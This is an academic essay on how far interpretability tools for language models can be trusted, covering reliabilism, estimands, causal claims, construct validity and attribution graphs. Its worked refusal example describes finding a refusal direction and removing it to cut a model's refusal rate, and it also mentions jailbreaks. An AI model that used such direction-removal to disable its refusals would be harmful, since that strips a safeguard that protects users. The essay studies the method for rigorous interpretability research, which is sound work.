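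In a well-known demonstration, LIME showed that a classifier distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) uses the case as an example of a classifier that relies on irrelevant features. The researchers had good reason to trust LIME's explanation because they had deliberately trained the classifier on photos in which every wolf stood in snow. An auditor who sees LIME highlight the snow in somebody else's classifier lacks that reason and needs other evidence that the method works. Ferrario and Loi (2022) ask how explanation methods fit into computational reliabilism. At the least, these methods need their own reliability indicators.

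If external evidence can justify trusting an interpretability tool, it can also justify trusting the target model, so an auditor could skip interpretability and rely on the model's record wherever future uses will resemble past ones. Interpretability is useful where they might not, but only if the tool's job is easier to test than the model's, as it often is. A researcher can check a probe for the past tense on thousands of labelled sentences, while nobody can check a model in every situation it will meet. This advantage shrinks as the claims made for the tool become broader, and a tool meant to detect any hidden aim in any model may be as hard to test as the models themselves.

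### Tools as instruments

Scientists already trust instruments whose inner workings they haven't checked. Durán gives the example of the microscope, and attributes its reliability to the laws of optics behind its design, the observer's training, and a community that can dispute her reports. Interpretability has no equivalent to the laws of optics, but the philosopher Ian Hacking argued in 1981 that microscopes depend on them less than people assume. Biologists were making discoveries with microscopes long before Ernst Abbe worked out in the 1870s how diffraction forms the image.

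Hacking thought that people had good reasons to trust what they saw through a microscope. Technicians can draw a grid with a letter in each square, shrink it photographically until it is too small to see, and deposit metal in its shape. Anyone who looks at it under a microscope sees the same lettered grid, and knows the image is right because people made the grid that way. Biologists have mounted blood platelets on such grids. Under an electron microscope the platelets contain small dense bodies, and a fluorescence microscope, which works on different physical principles, shows bodies in the same places. It would be a remarkable coincidence if both instruments produced the same false image. Biologists can also interfere with what they see, for instance by injecting fluid into a cell and watching it change.

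Interpretability researchers can copy each of these methods by building networks with known mechanisms, comparing tools and altering activations. Comparing tools is the weakest of the three. An electron beam and fluorescent light have little in common, but probes and sparse autoencoders are both used to look for directions in activation space, often in the same recorded activations. If the target model stores a concept in some other way, both may give wrong results. Agreement between a probe and a patching experiment is stronger evidence because patching doesn't depend on a trained classifier.

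Ramón Alvarado has argued that computer simulations are instruments too, rather than a kind of theory or experiment. In *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism* (2024), he raises three problems for Durán's approach: whether warrant passes from its sources to the device, whether anyone can account for a device's reliability without considering features inside it, and how to deal with opacity about errors. The second problem matters because evidence from outside is much more useful to people who also know how the device works. Years of correct readings in a mild climate are evidence that a mercury thermometer works, but only someone who knows what is inside could predict that it will fail at about −39°C, when mercury freezes. Similarly, someone who knows about the penalty in a sparse autoencoder's training can predict that the tool may understate the strength of features, even if its record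 is excellent.

The comparison with instruments has limits. Duede argues that people justify trust in instruments and trust in experts in different ways, and that the reliability of deep learning cannot be reduced to that of either. Code for activation patching is close to an ordinary instrument, but a sparse autoencoder is harder to classify because its dictionary is learned.

### What interpretability can borrow

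According to Winsberg, simulations get their credibility from both established theory and modelling techniques that have worked before. In a passage that Durán and Formanek quote, he writes that such techniques bring "independent warrant for belief in the models they are used to build". They can add this support even when they contradict the theory. Since about 1950, for example, physicists who simulate shock waves have added artificial viscosity, a thickness that the real fluid doesn't have, so that the shock spreads over several grid cells and the program can handle it. They trust this technique because simulations that use it have often matched experiments.

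Interpretability lacks a background theory, but researchers know a network's architecture exactly, so they can calculate what each attention head added to the residual stream without a hypothesis about what the head is for. They can also use controls, interventions and tests on fresh data, which are methods from experimental science and statistics with a long record on many kinds of systems. These methods strongly support claims about which parts affect an output, but give much weaker support to claims about what those parts represent.

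Sparse autoencoders also borrow from signal processing. Mathematicians have proved that certain methods can recover the hidden directions behind a set of data if each data point is a sum of a few of them and the directions are different enough from one another. But nobody has established that a language model's activations meet these conditions, so the theorems provide little support for sparse autoencoders. Durán and Formanek similarly warn that techniques with a good history can become a source of error when people move them to a completely different field.

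Durán uses the dismissive phrase "just a bunch of data analysis" for methods that find patterns without any connection to scientific knowledge. He contrasts them with BenevolentAI, a system that proposed the arthritis drug baricitinib as a treatment for Covid-19. Its builders had given it a graph of known relationships between diseases, genes and drugs, so its proposal had some support from the start. Durán imagines a version without this knowledge and says researchers should believe its proposals only after relating them to what they know about the disease and running clinical trials. A sparse autoencoder is more like the imagined version than the real one. Researchers can still be justified in believing its findings, but nearly all the support has to come from tests they run afterwards.

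### Where the chain of checks ends

Sometimes the evidence for one opaque tool comes from another. Suppose a sparse autoencoder yields a feature, a language model writes a label for it, and a second language model scores how well the label fits. An auditor who believes the label because of its score is relying on three trained networks that nobody can survey. Someone may then offer a fourth as evidence that the scores are reliable. Durán and Formanek ask where such a chain ends and say they can't answer.

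Goldman's theory stops the regress by not requiring reasons. Beddor defends a version of this against a sceptic who doubts the senses. If someone believes her eyesight is reliable because she remembers how often it has been right, and forming the belief that way is itself reliable, then her belief is justified even if she can't prove it to the sceptic. This may be a good account of justification, but it doesn't help an auditor much. She has to decide whether these particular tools are reliable, and she can't settle that by learning that her belief would be justified if they were.

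A more useful answer is to end the chain with something people can check without another tool of the same kind. This might be a short piece of code, a network built by hand to contain a known mechanism, or a prediction about the target model's behaviour that anyone can test. People make mistakes about these too, but others can find the mistakes by ordinary means.

Short chains are also better than long ones. If a finding depends on four links, each with an independent 90% chance of being sound, the chance that all four are sound is about 66%. But the links may not be independent. Two language models trained on similar text may share a misunderstanding, and then the second will give a high score to the first one's wrong label.

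### Experts and the people affected

Few auditors can follow a chain of checks to its end, so they rely on experts. Durán's third type of indicator allows for this reliance. After BenevolentAI proposed baricitinib, Ennio Favalli and colleagues warned that the drug could weaken patients' defences against other viruses, especially in people with poor immunity. The team behind the proposal accepted the limits, and research on the drug continued. The debate helped establish which patients the proposal was good for, which an accuracy score could not have done.

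Inkeri Koskinen doubts that this kind of trust extends to opaque AI. Scientists normally rely on colleagues who can answer for their part of the work. Koskinen argues that developers can't answer for processing that is opaque to them, and that explanation methods don't supply the missing public reasons. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, disagrees on both points and notes that even science done entirely by people always involves some uncertainty, because any generalisation from evidence may turn out wrong. Peters is right that uncertainty alone is no reason to withhold trust. But agreement among experts is much stronger evidence if they have checked the finding separately, and in a young field many of them have learned the same tools and assumptions.

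Smart and colleagues accept that a reliable process can justify belief in a model's output, but they deny that this is enough when the output affects someone's life. A prisoner who stays in jail because of a risk score can't argue with the model or tell it about special circumstances. Smart and colleagues hold that such a decision needs a moral justification, which requires that people can contest it and that somebody is accountable for it. They recommend adding human procedures around the model to provide both. Their argument shows only that acting on a reliable finding takes more than belief, so the belief itself may still be justified. If a developer cites a finding as a reason to release a model, the people at risk have a fair claim to see the evidence and dispute it.

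Humphreys attacks reliabilism more directly. He argues that a single terrible error can destroy trust in an algorithm even when errors are very rare, as when a face-recognition system with an excellent record identifies the wrong person as a murderer. Similarly, an interpretability tool could be right about 999 harmless components and miss the one that makes a model dangerous. Durán replies that people should often suspend trust rather than abandon it. If a system trained on bare faces fails when people start wearing masks, it may still be reliable for bare faces. He also suggests adopting a better indicator when one becomes available and asking the relevant community to scrutinise critical cases. These rules are sensible, but suspending trust when conditions change works only if somebody notices the change.

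### Reliable at what?

The engineers of the Ariane 5 rocket reused guidance software that had been reliable on Ariane 4's flight paths, and did not notice that it would be unreliable on Ariane 5's. About 37 seconds into the first flight in 1996, the rocket broke up because its horizontal velocity had produced a number too large for the 16 bits the software allowed. Dragonflies make a similar mistake. They find water by the way it polarises light, and because oil polarises light even more strongly, they sometimes land in pools of oil and get stuck.

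These cases are examples of the generality problem, which Earl Conee and Richard Feldman pressed against Goldman. Suppose Smith looks out of her window on a sunny day and comes to believe that there is a maple tree outside. The process she used could be described as perception, vision, vision in good light, or recognising maples from a certain distance. Each description is correct, and each may have a different reliability. Unless something determines which description to use, the question whether Smith's process was reliable has no definite answer.

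One proposal is to describe the process in whatever way comes naturally to people. Martin Jönsson showed participants clips from television crime dramas and asked how a character had come to believe something. For 12 of 16 questions, more than half the participants chose the same verb. This is little help with interpretability, where people have no settled everyday names for the processes and "the researchers used a probe" covers both good and terrible work. Jack Lyons's answer is more promising. He would describe a process by its algorithm and every variable that systematically affects how it runs, such as lighting or attention in vision. For a probe, these variables might include the layer, the size of the model, the kind of text and the way researchers chose the labels. Researchers can test which of these change the error rate. But the description can't be too narrow, because a process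 that has happened only once has no useful track record.

The range of cases matters even if the tool's error rates stay the same throughout. A tool might flag 90% of the components that have some function and wrongly flag 10% of those that don't. If half of 1,000 components have the function, the tool flags 450 correctly and 50 by mistake, so 90% of its positive findings are true. If only 50 of the 1,000 have it, the tool flags 45 correctly and 95 by mistake, so 32% of its positive findings are true. An auditor who hears that a tool is 90% accurate still needs to know what the tool detects, in which models, and how common it is there.

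## Stating the claim so that it can be tested

Many interpretability claims don't specify what would make them true, so nobody can measure how often the tools behind them are right. One example is "this direction is the refusal feature". Developers train chat models to refuse some requests, such as those for help making a weapon. Researchers often look for a direction for refusal in activation space by subtracting a model's average activations on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones. Someone who calls the result "the refusal feature" might mean that it predicts refusals, that adding it makes the model refuse, that the model's own computation uses it to determine whether to refuse, or that nothing else in the model has this function. An experiment can support one of these claims without being evidence for or against the others.

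### From a loose claim to an estimand

A good first step is to identify a quantity that would settle the claim if somebody could compute it exactly. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call this the estimand. Barez and colleagues give one that suits many claims, the share of the model's performance on a task that disappears when researchers ablate a component. That share depends on how they ablate the component and which inputs they use, so a testable claim has to state both, along with how accurate it needs to be.

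| Part of the claim | What the loose version leaves open | One way to fill it in |
|---|---|---|
| Estimand | Whether "is" means predicts, causes or computes | The model's refusal rate after researchers remove the direction |
| Allowed interventions | Where and how to remove it | Subtract whatever part of the activations lies along the direction, at every token and layer |
| Inputs | Which requests | 500 harmful requests in English that the model normally refuses, none of them used to find the direction |
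| Required accuracy | How large the effect must be, and what else may change | A refusal rate below 10%, with a loss of at most 2 points on a test of general knowledge |

The numbers are invented, but they make the claim refutable. If the model still refuses 40% of the requests, the claim is false, whereas a supporter of "this is the refusal feature" could dismiss that result. The new version also doesn't imply that the direction is the only one of its kind. A researcher who believes it is the only one has to say so separately and find evidence.

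### Three kinds of question about refusal

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions onto three rungs of a ladder, from lowest to highest: association (whether two things go together in observed data), intervention (whether changing one thing changes the other), and counterfactuals (whether the outcome in a particular case would have been different if something else had been different). Evidence from one rung is not enough for a claim on a higher one. Joshi and colleagues use refusal as their example, with *h* standing for the activations at some layer and *y* for whether the model refuses.

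To test for association, researchers label prompts by whether the model refused and check whether a layer's activations *h* predict the label *y*, that is, whether *p*(*y* | *h*) differs from *p*(*y*). If it does, they can say that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the model represents refusal there or that the layer computes it. An earlier layer might represent something else, such as the topic of weapons, that influences both these activations and the refusal.

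In an intervention, researchers replace the activations with a chosen value *h̃*, written do(*h* := *h̃*), and compare *p*(*y* | do(*h* := *h̃*)) with the normal refusal rate. A difference supports the claim that intervening here changes refusal under the tested conditions. It does not show that they have found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold for new jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals). The same limit applies to steering, where researchers add a multiple of the direction to the activations. If refusals rise as they add more of it, they have a way to control refusal, but the direction may mix several concepts, and the model may not normally use it.

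The counterfactual question is what change to the activations would have made the model refuse a single prompt that has already jailbroken it. A correct answer holds for that forward pass but may not hold for other prompts. The question can't be answered from average effects, because an intervention might raise the refusal rate from 40% to 70% while turning some of the original refusals into compliance.

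Joshi and colleagues regard counterfactual claims as largely unverifiable, because they require a structural model that specifies what stays the same when one thing changes. This is a serious obstacle in medicine, where no patient can both take a drug and not take it, but much less so for a language model. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, treats the network as the structural model and points out that it contains no randomness, so a given input and intervention always produce the same output. If the model samples its words at random, researchers can reuse the same random numbers. They can therefore rerun the jailbreak with changed activations and see whether the model refuses.

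Rerunning the model does not settle counterfactuals about concepts, such as "the model would have refused if it had recognised the request as dangerous", because researchers would first have to decide which activations count as recognising danger. Joshi and colleagues' pessimism seems justified for claims like this.

### Explanations as surrogate models

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) puts these choices into a general form. Its title refers to a brain-scanning study in which a standard analysis found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead fish. The paper treats every explanation as a surrogate model that people can use to predict what the target model will do. Three choices define the task:

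- μ, a distribution over queries, which fixes the questions the explanation should answer and how much each one counts;
- *E*, the class of admissible explanations, such as single directions or sets of attention heads;
- *D*, a measure of the discrepancy between the explanation's answer and the true one.

The risk of an explanation *e* is its average error over the queries:

*L*(*e*) = average of *D*(*q*(*C*), *Sₑ*(*q*)) over queries *q* drawn from μ

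Here *C* is the target model together with the inputs of interest, *q*(*C*) is the true answer to a query, and *Sₑ*(*q*) is the answer that follows from the explanation. The best explanation is the one in *E* with the lowest risk.

Suppose someone proposes that a model refuses exactly when its activations lie far enough along a certain direction. Removing the direction should then reduce the refusal rate to 0%, and adding it should raise the rate to 100%. In the experiment, the rates are 5% and 60%, so the errors are 5 and 40 points. The same results give a risk, or weighted average error, of 22.5 points if the two queries count equally, but 8.5 points if removal gets 90% of the weight.

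Asiaee's experiments include a real case of this. A small network that recognises handwritten digits was explained by a reduced version, which kept the 256 of 512 units in one layer whose activations varied most. Each test replaced some of those units' activations in both networks with values from another image, then compared the networks' answers. The networks agreed 99% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of replacement, but 69% of the time when the chance was 50%. Calling the reduced network "99% faithful" without giving the replacement rate would be true but quite misleading.

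Asiaee also shows how to test a claim against an accuracy that researchers have set in advance. For a score between 0 and 1, the number of runs needed to estimate its average to within ε, with probability 1 − δ, is at most

*n* = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

A margin of 5 percentage points with 95% confidence takes 738 runs. The formula assumes that researchers fix the number of runs beforehand, and Asiaee provides other methods for researchers who decide when to stop as the results come in. In one test on the circuit for finding the right name, Asiaee copied the normal activations of the three name movers into runs on altered sentences. This restored 96% of the model's preference for the right name on average, and 110 runs were enough to establish that the true figure was at least 90%.

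This certifies the size of the score but, as Asiaee acknowledges, not that the score captures the mechanism of interest. The name movers come near the end of the circuit, so copying their activations may bring in the finished answer regardless of how the earlier heads arrived at it.

The formal version helps diagnose failures. If even the best explanation in *E* has a high risk, the class is wrong. For example, it may be that no single direction accounts for refusal, in which case searching for a better direction won't help. If several explanations tie for the lowest risk, the evidence doesn't single one out. Researchers can still pick queries that favour a preferred explanation, but the framework makes that choice visible to others. *The Dead Salmons* requires only that researchers be able to state their choices, not that they write out the symbols.

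### How often claims go beyond the evidence

Two groups have tried to measure how often papers claim more than their methods can support. In a pilot study by Joshi and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, read 50 interpretability papers under human supervision and extracted 186 claims. It rated each claim's method and wording separately on Pearl's ladder. For wording, "correlates with" counted as association, "mediates" as intervention, and "encodes" or "the circuit" as counterfactual. The wording was on a higher rung than the method in 99 of the 185 validly scored claims, or 53.5%. In most of these cases the gap was one rung, typically because researchers had done a patching experiment and then described a component as "performing" a task. The average rate of such overclaiming was 64% in papers on circuit discovery and 35% in applied papers.

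The percentage depends heavily on who does the coding. When seven language models recoded the claims from the same instructions, their figures ranged from 34% to 66%. One of the seven was Opus 4.5 again, which got 42% this time. The fact-checking against the original papers covered only 43 claims, and 16% of those needed corrections, mostly about where in the paper the claim appeared. The coding scheme also conflicts with the paper's own checklist for authors, which treats "encodes" as a claim of association, as many researchers do. When Joshi and colleagues recoded 12 claims whose gap came only from such conventions, the rate fell to 47%.

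The study is good evidence that strong wording is common, but the true rate could be anywhere from a third to two thirds. It also measures the wording of claims, not their truth. One paper that scored badly had described its results as "fully reverse-engineering" an algorithm, but several other groups had replicated those results.

Lin and Liu (2026) instead checked whether papers state their identification assumptions, which are the conditions under which the evidence would support the causal claim. They first chose 10 papers and had one person code them, searching the main texts as well as the abstracts. None had a section devoted to these assumptions, though six discussed them in part. Two people then coded 30 papers and again found no such section. They also judged that 19 to 26 of the 30, depending on how their disagreements are resolved, offered a good score, such as a large ablation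 effect, in place of the assumptions.

For the 30 papers, however, the coders saw only the abstract and basic details such as the title and venue. An abstract can't show whether the paper has a section on assumptions, so zero out of 30 is almost no evidence about the main texts. Lin and Liu call this finding robust because every coder reproduced it, but none of the coders saw the main texts. Zero out of 10 is better evidence, although it comes from a small, hand-picked sample. The count of 19 to 26 is not very reliable either. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the two coders scored 0.43 on that question and 0.26 on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions at all.

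Lin and Liu's recommendation doesn't depend on these counts. Every causal claim rests on assumptions, and readers can't evaluate unstated ones. For the circuit that Wang and colleagues found, they would list three: that the circuit includes every path that contributes to the task, that patching doesn't activate paths the model normally leaves unused, and that the lead of "Mary" over "John" captures the behaviour. An auditor can write such a list herself and can often use it to decide what to check. For instance, the first assumption is doubtful because the account leaves out the MLPs.

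### Accurate enough for what?

Engineers validate a simulation for an intended use. Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, develops a similar view of scientific models in general, arguing that people should assess a model by its adequacy for a particular purpose rather than by how accurately it represents its target overall. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022) gives an example from climate science. Scientists gave less weight to some models of the CMIP6 generation, or left them out, when estimating future warming but not when estimating some other variables, so the same model could be inadequate for one question and acceptable for another.

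A direction in activation space might be good enough for one job and not for another. If a company wants to flag requests that its model is likely to refuse, it doesn't matter whether the direction actually tracks the topic of weapons, as long as that topic and refusals go together in the requests it receives. The difference matters a great deal if the company wants to stop the model from refusing harmless questions about military history. Joshi and colleagues similarly argue that sorting inputs into two classes requires less exact knowledge of a model's representations than steering does, and that editing individual pieces of knowledge requires the most.

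*High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) reports that researchers have no agreed way to assess whether an interpretation is complete, minimal or generalisable. It suggests a measure like *R*², the share of the variation in data that a regression explains. This would make findings easier to compare, but people would still have to decide how much is enough. A circuit that restores 96% of a model's preference may be fine for teaching how attention heads work together, but it would be poor evidence that the model doesn't do something else on one input in a thousand.

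In *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, Wallis (2026) objects that adequacy for purpose can be a poor standard when the people who produce data aren't the people who use it. Wallis's example is software for studying microbes, but interpretability has the same division of labour. A team that publishes a sparse autoencoder can't foresee everything others will do with it. The team can at least report which interventions and inputs it tested and how accurate the results were, so that an auditor can see whether those tests cover her purpose. If they don't, she needs a new test, which she may be unable to run without access to the target model.

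### From an effect to a role

Even a precise statement about an effect leaves out what the component does, which is what most people want to know. Psychologists have a similar difficulty with traits such as anxiety, which they can measure only indirectly, for example with a questionnaire. They call the trait a construct, and a questionnaire has construct validity if it measures that trait. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) traces the idea to a 1955 paper by Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl. The idea also applies to experiments, because the definition quoted in *Evaluating Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2023) covers variables that researchers manipulate as well as those they measure.

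In the circuit for finding the right name, the measurement is the drop in the lead of "Mary" over "John" when a head's output is replaced. The construct is the head's role as a name mover, which copies a name. The same measurement fits other roles, since the head might raise the score of any capitalised word it attends to, or send a signal that later heads use to pick the name. Hu and colleagues describe this as the difference between causal relevance and causal role, and give an example from neuroscience. When researchers suddenly silence a certain brain region in zebra finches, the birds' singing is disrupted at once, but birds with permanent damage to the region recover their song. The sudden silencing had disturbed other circuits downstream, so its effect did not reliably show what the region itself does.

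Hu and colleagues recommend stating the proposed operation and working out what else should happen if the proposal is right. If an attention head copies names, replacing the name it attends to should make it raise the score of the new name instead. The head should also copy names in sentences unlike the ones used to find it, and it should not raise the scores of names it doesn't attend to. These predictions correspond to two standard requirements that *The Proxy Presumption* (2026) takes from the social sciences: a measure should agree with measures of related things and stay distinct from measures of irrelevant things.

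*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) carried out the swap on a group of heads that support the repeated name, which is the wrong answer. It replaced what the heads read at the name's first mention with a different name and left the second mention alone. In every setting tested, the original name's score fell and the substitute's rose by a similar amount. Heads that merely responded to repetition would not be expected to raise the substitute's score, so "copying" is justified here.

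A claimed role can also pass several easier tests and then fail one like this. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, studied how Qwen2.5-7B, a language model from Alibaba, adds and subtracts clock times. Ablating five heads made the right answer about 6.5 times less likely and did much less damage on other kinds of task. Restoring the most important head's normal activation at the prompt positions repaired 82% of the damage. Many researchers would conclude from these results that this head signals which operation to perform.

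Quirke then moved the head's activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt, which made the answer that addition would give about 3.4 times as likely. But an activation from another subtraction prompt made that same answer about 3.8 times as likely, so the patch was moving general context rather than an instruction to add. Across three models, Quirke ran the full test on about eight of fifteen combinations of model and task, and found no head that carried an operation cleanly into another prompt. This counts against calling the Qwen head an "addition head", though the model still needs the head for the task.

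*Measurement and Fairness* (2019) emphasises that construct validity is always a matter of degree. A label that looks plausible has passed only the weakest test, and further tests may change it. For example, Wang and colleagues guessed that the two negative name movers help the model hedge. *Copy Suppression* (2023) replaced the signal that these heads receive from the name movers with one from sentences about other people. The heads then no longer attended more to "Mary" than to "John". Apparently, they had been responding to the name movers' output and suppressing a word that the model was already about to copy. The original measurements still stand, but the explanation of what the heads do has changed.

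## Checking that the tool computes what it says

Engineers try to verify that a simulation solves its equations correctly before they validate its output against the real world, because that comparison reveals little if the equations were solved badly. Interpretability tools need the same check. A researcher should make sure that her tool computes the patching score she intended before she asks what the score reveals about a mechanism.

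### Manufactured solutions and finer grids

Engineers verify code by running it on problems with known exact answers. *A General Strategy for Physics-Based Model Validation* (Sornette, Davis and colleagues, 2007) lists several standard ones for fluid dynamics, such as the Sedov explosion, in which a blast wave spreads from a single point. Few realistic equations have exact solutions, so engineers also construct problems by choosing a solution first and then working out which equation it solves.

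Suppose a program solves *u*″(*x*) = *f*(*x*) for *x* between 0 and 1, where *u* is zero at both ends. An engineer picks the solution *u* = sin(π*x*). Differentiating it twice gives *f* = −π² sin(π*x*), so she gives the program this *f* and compares its answer with the sine curve. At the midpoint, the true value is 1. With a standard method, a correct program returns about 1.0083 when it divides the line into 10 intervals and 1.0021 when it uses 20. Halving the spacing cuts the error to a quarter, as theory predicts for this method. If the error had only halved, she would suspect a bug, even though both answers look reasonable. The sine curve doesn't have to describe anything real, because the test only checks whether the program solves the equation correctly.

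Solution verification deals with the problem the engineer actually cares about, which has no known exact answer. She runs the program on finer and finer grids and watches how the result changes. Here are three results, each from a grid twice as fine as the one before:

| Grid | Result | Change | Estimated error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 0.900 | | 0.080 |
| Twice as fine | 0.960 | 0.060 | 0.020 |
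| Four times as fine | 0.975 | 0.015 | 0.005 |

If the error is proportional to *hᵖ*, where *h* is the grid spacing, then each halving of *h* divides the change by 2ᵖ. Here the change fell by a factor of 0.060/0.015 = 4, so 2ᵖ = 4 and the order of convergence, *p*, is 2. The engineer can then estimate the result on an infinitely fine grid:

0.975 + (0.975 − 0.960)/(2² − 1) = 0.980

The last column of the table comes from subtracting each result from 0.980. The estimate assumes that the pattern continues, which is more believable if theory also gives the method an order of 2. Even then, 0.980 is only the solution of the equations, which may describe the storm badly. The engineer Patrick Roache, whom Sornette and colleagues quote, expected his field to settle verification questions within about ten years but thought validation questions "will always be with us".

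### Comparing an approximation with the exact answer

Code for patching is easier to verify than code for simulating fluids. If a researcher replaces an activation with its own value, the output should not change. If she replaces the whole residual stream at one layer with the stream from another prompt of the same length, the output should match that prompt's output. To check that the code patches the right head, she can compare activations saved with and without the patch. Among the heads in that layer, only the chosen one should differ. These tests have exact answers, apart from tiny rounding differences that arise when a graphics processor adds numbers in a different order.

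Many tools don't do the exact calculation, though. Exact patching takes a separate run for every component, so researchers who want to test millions of them often estimate the effects from derivatives. If *a* is an activation, *a*′ its replacement and *M* the score for the output, then

change in *M* ≈ (*a*′ − *a*) × ∂*M*/∂*a*

This works well if the score changes nearly linearly between *a* and *a*′, but it can fail badly at a threshold. In some networks, for example, a neuron outputs zero when its input is negative and otherwise passes the input on. If the input is −0.1, the derivative is zero, so the estimated effect of any patch to the input through this neuron is also zero. But a patch that raises the input by 1 would make the neuron output 0.9.

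*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) measured how much such thresholds matter. The sparse autoencoders in the main experiment, trained on the small language model Pythia-70M, keep only the 16 highest-scoring of their 32,768 features at each token. Li set one feature to zero and compared the estimated changes in the next layer's features with the exact changes from rerunning the model. On a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than predicting no change, the median error was 0.739. In 84% of cases, the intervention changed which features were in the top 16, but the estimate assumed the list stayed the same. Adding the predicted change to every feature's score and picking the top 16 again reduced the error to 0.121.

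Unlike someone simulating a storm, a researcher with access to the target model can get the exact result by running the model again. Even if exact patching is too slow to use on every component, she can use it on a random sample and report the approximation's error. In Li's timings, exact recomputation was faster than the corrected estimate, so the estimate isn't always worth using.

### What a sparse autoencoder leaves out

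A sparse autoencoder rebuilds a model's list of activations, *h*, but the rebuilt list, *ĥ*, is never quite the same. The simplest measure of the gap is the share of the variation in *h* that *ĥ* doesn't reproduce. For the pair of autoencoders in Li's main experiment, this share was 12.5% at one layer and 14.8% at the next. But this measure gives every part of the activations equal weight. The model might hardly use the missing part, or might rely on it for the behaviour that an auditor is worried about.

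A better test is to put *ĥ* into the model in place of *h*, let the rest of the forward pass continue, and measure how much the loss (the usual measure of prediction error) increases. Suppose the loss is normally 3.0, rises to 3.3 with the autoencoder in place, and rises to 8.0 if researchers set the activations to zero. Researchers could then report that the autoencoder recovers 94% of the loss, since 4.7 is 94% of 5.0. Despite the high percentage, a rise of 0.3 means that the model typically gives the correct next token about 26% less probability than before. An auditor should therefore ask for the increase in loss itself, and for its value on the kind of text the finding is about, because an autoencoder that does well on average may do much worse on rare inputs.

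### Attribution graphs and the replacement model

These errors matter more when a tool links features across many layers. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced Anthropic's method for drawing attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how a model gets from one prompt to one output token. The method uses a cross-layer transcoder, which, like a sparse autoencoder, has a large dictionary of features with only a few active at once. But the transcoder learns to imitate the MLPs rather than to rebuild a list of activations. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

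Researchers can build a replacement model by substituting the transcoder's features for the original model's MLPs and keeping its attention heads. Ameisen and colleagues tested one with 10 million features on an 18-layer research model, and its top choice for the next token matched the original's 50% of the time. To exclude easy cases, they used only tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The average reconstruction error was about 11.5%. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model that Anthropic released in October 2024, it was 21.7%, even with 30 million features.

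A match half the time is not good enough for explaining individual outputs, so the researchers build a *local* replacement model for each prompt. They run the original model and record its attention patterns (how strongly each token draws on each earlier one), along with the factors it uses to rescale activations. They hold all of these fixed. Then, at every layer and token, they add an error term:

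error = the MLP's actual output − the transcoder's version of it

With the error terms in place, the local replacement model reproduces every activation and output of the original model on that prompt. This exact match is no evidence that the transcoder is good. The error terms correct whatever the transcoder gets wrong, so the match would be exact even with a terrible transcoder.

The error terms are useful because they make the unexplained part visible. In the graph, the nodes are tokens, active features, error terms and possible outputs, and each arrow has a number for how much one node adds to another. For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports a path from features for Dallas through features for Texas to the answer "Austin". An error node has arrows going out but none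 coming in, so a path traced back from the answer stops if it reaches one. When Claude 3.5 Haiku received a scrambled request for malware, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, and Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace where the model's refusal came from.

A graph could also leave out an important part of the computation without having any error nodes, because the tool holds attention fixed. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "B", for 1945, to a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended. The graph traced this answer back to option B in the question but did not explain how the model had picked the right option, because that happened through attention.

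Ameisen and colleagues also altered features in both the local replacement model and the original model to check whether the two respond alike. One layer later, the changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The discrepancies grew considerably over the following layers. In another test, they ablated features on 20 prompts and found a rank correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the measured effect. The graphs are therefore a good source of hypotheses, but an auditor shouldn't treat a long chain of arrows as established.

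Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They acknowledge that the published examples are successes, and that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. A reader who sees ten clear graphs should therefore ask how many prompts the researchers tried. The researchers also judged for themselves which insights were satisfying, and they could have been satisfied by a wrong explanation.

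### Improvements since 2025

Researchers outside Anthropic can now build these tools. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) released open-source code and trained a transcoder on Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about a billion weights, in 17 hours on eight processors. They report a completeness score of about 0.95 and a replacement score of about 0.8 for this model and GPT-2. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) defines completeness as the share of the important nodes' inputs that doesn't come from error nodes, and the replacement score as the share of paths from prompt to output that avoid error nodes. An example graph from Ameisen and colleagues scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement.

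The newer scores are higher, but they come from different models and prompts, so they don't show that the method has improved by that much. Draye and colleagues' transcoders explained only 70 to 80% of the variation in the MLP outputs, so a graph can score well even if the transcoders miss a substantial part of that variation.

Removing the error terms makes the test harder. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) did this with a model that classifies images. Accuracy stayed close to the original model's when transcoders replaced only the late layers, but fell when they replaced all the layers in sequence, because errors from each layer carried into the next.

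Researchers have also made progress on attention. In July 2025, Anthropic's team published a method on its website, the Transformer Circuits Thread, for explaining attention patterns through features. Neuronpedia (2026), an online platform for exploring features, released tools from the OpenMOSS group that include attention in the graphs. Both address a gap in what the tool sets out to compute, which verification could not have closed.

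### A bigger dictionary is not a finer grid

The earlier calculation can also be applied to the size of a dictionary instead of the fineness of a grid. Suppose three sparse autoencoders, each twice the size of the last, explained 90.0%, 96.0% and 97.5% of the variation in a model's activations. The calculation would predict that an enormous one would explain 98.0%. Even if that prediction were right, it wouldn't show whether the features were the ones the model uses.

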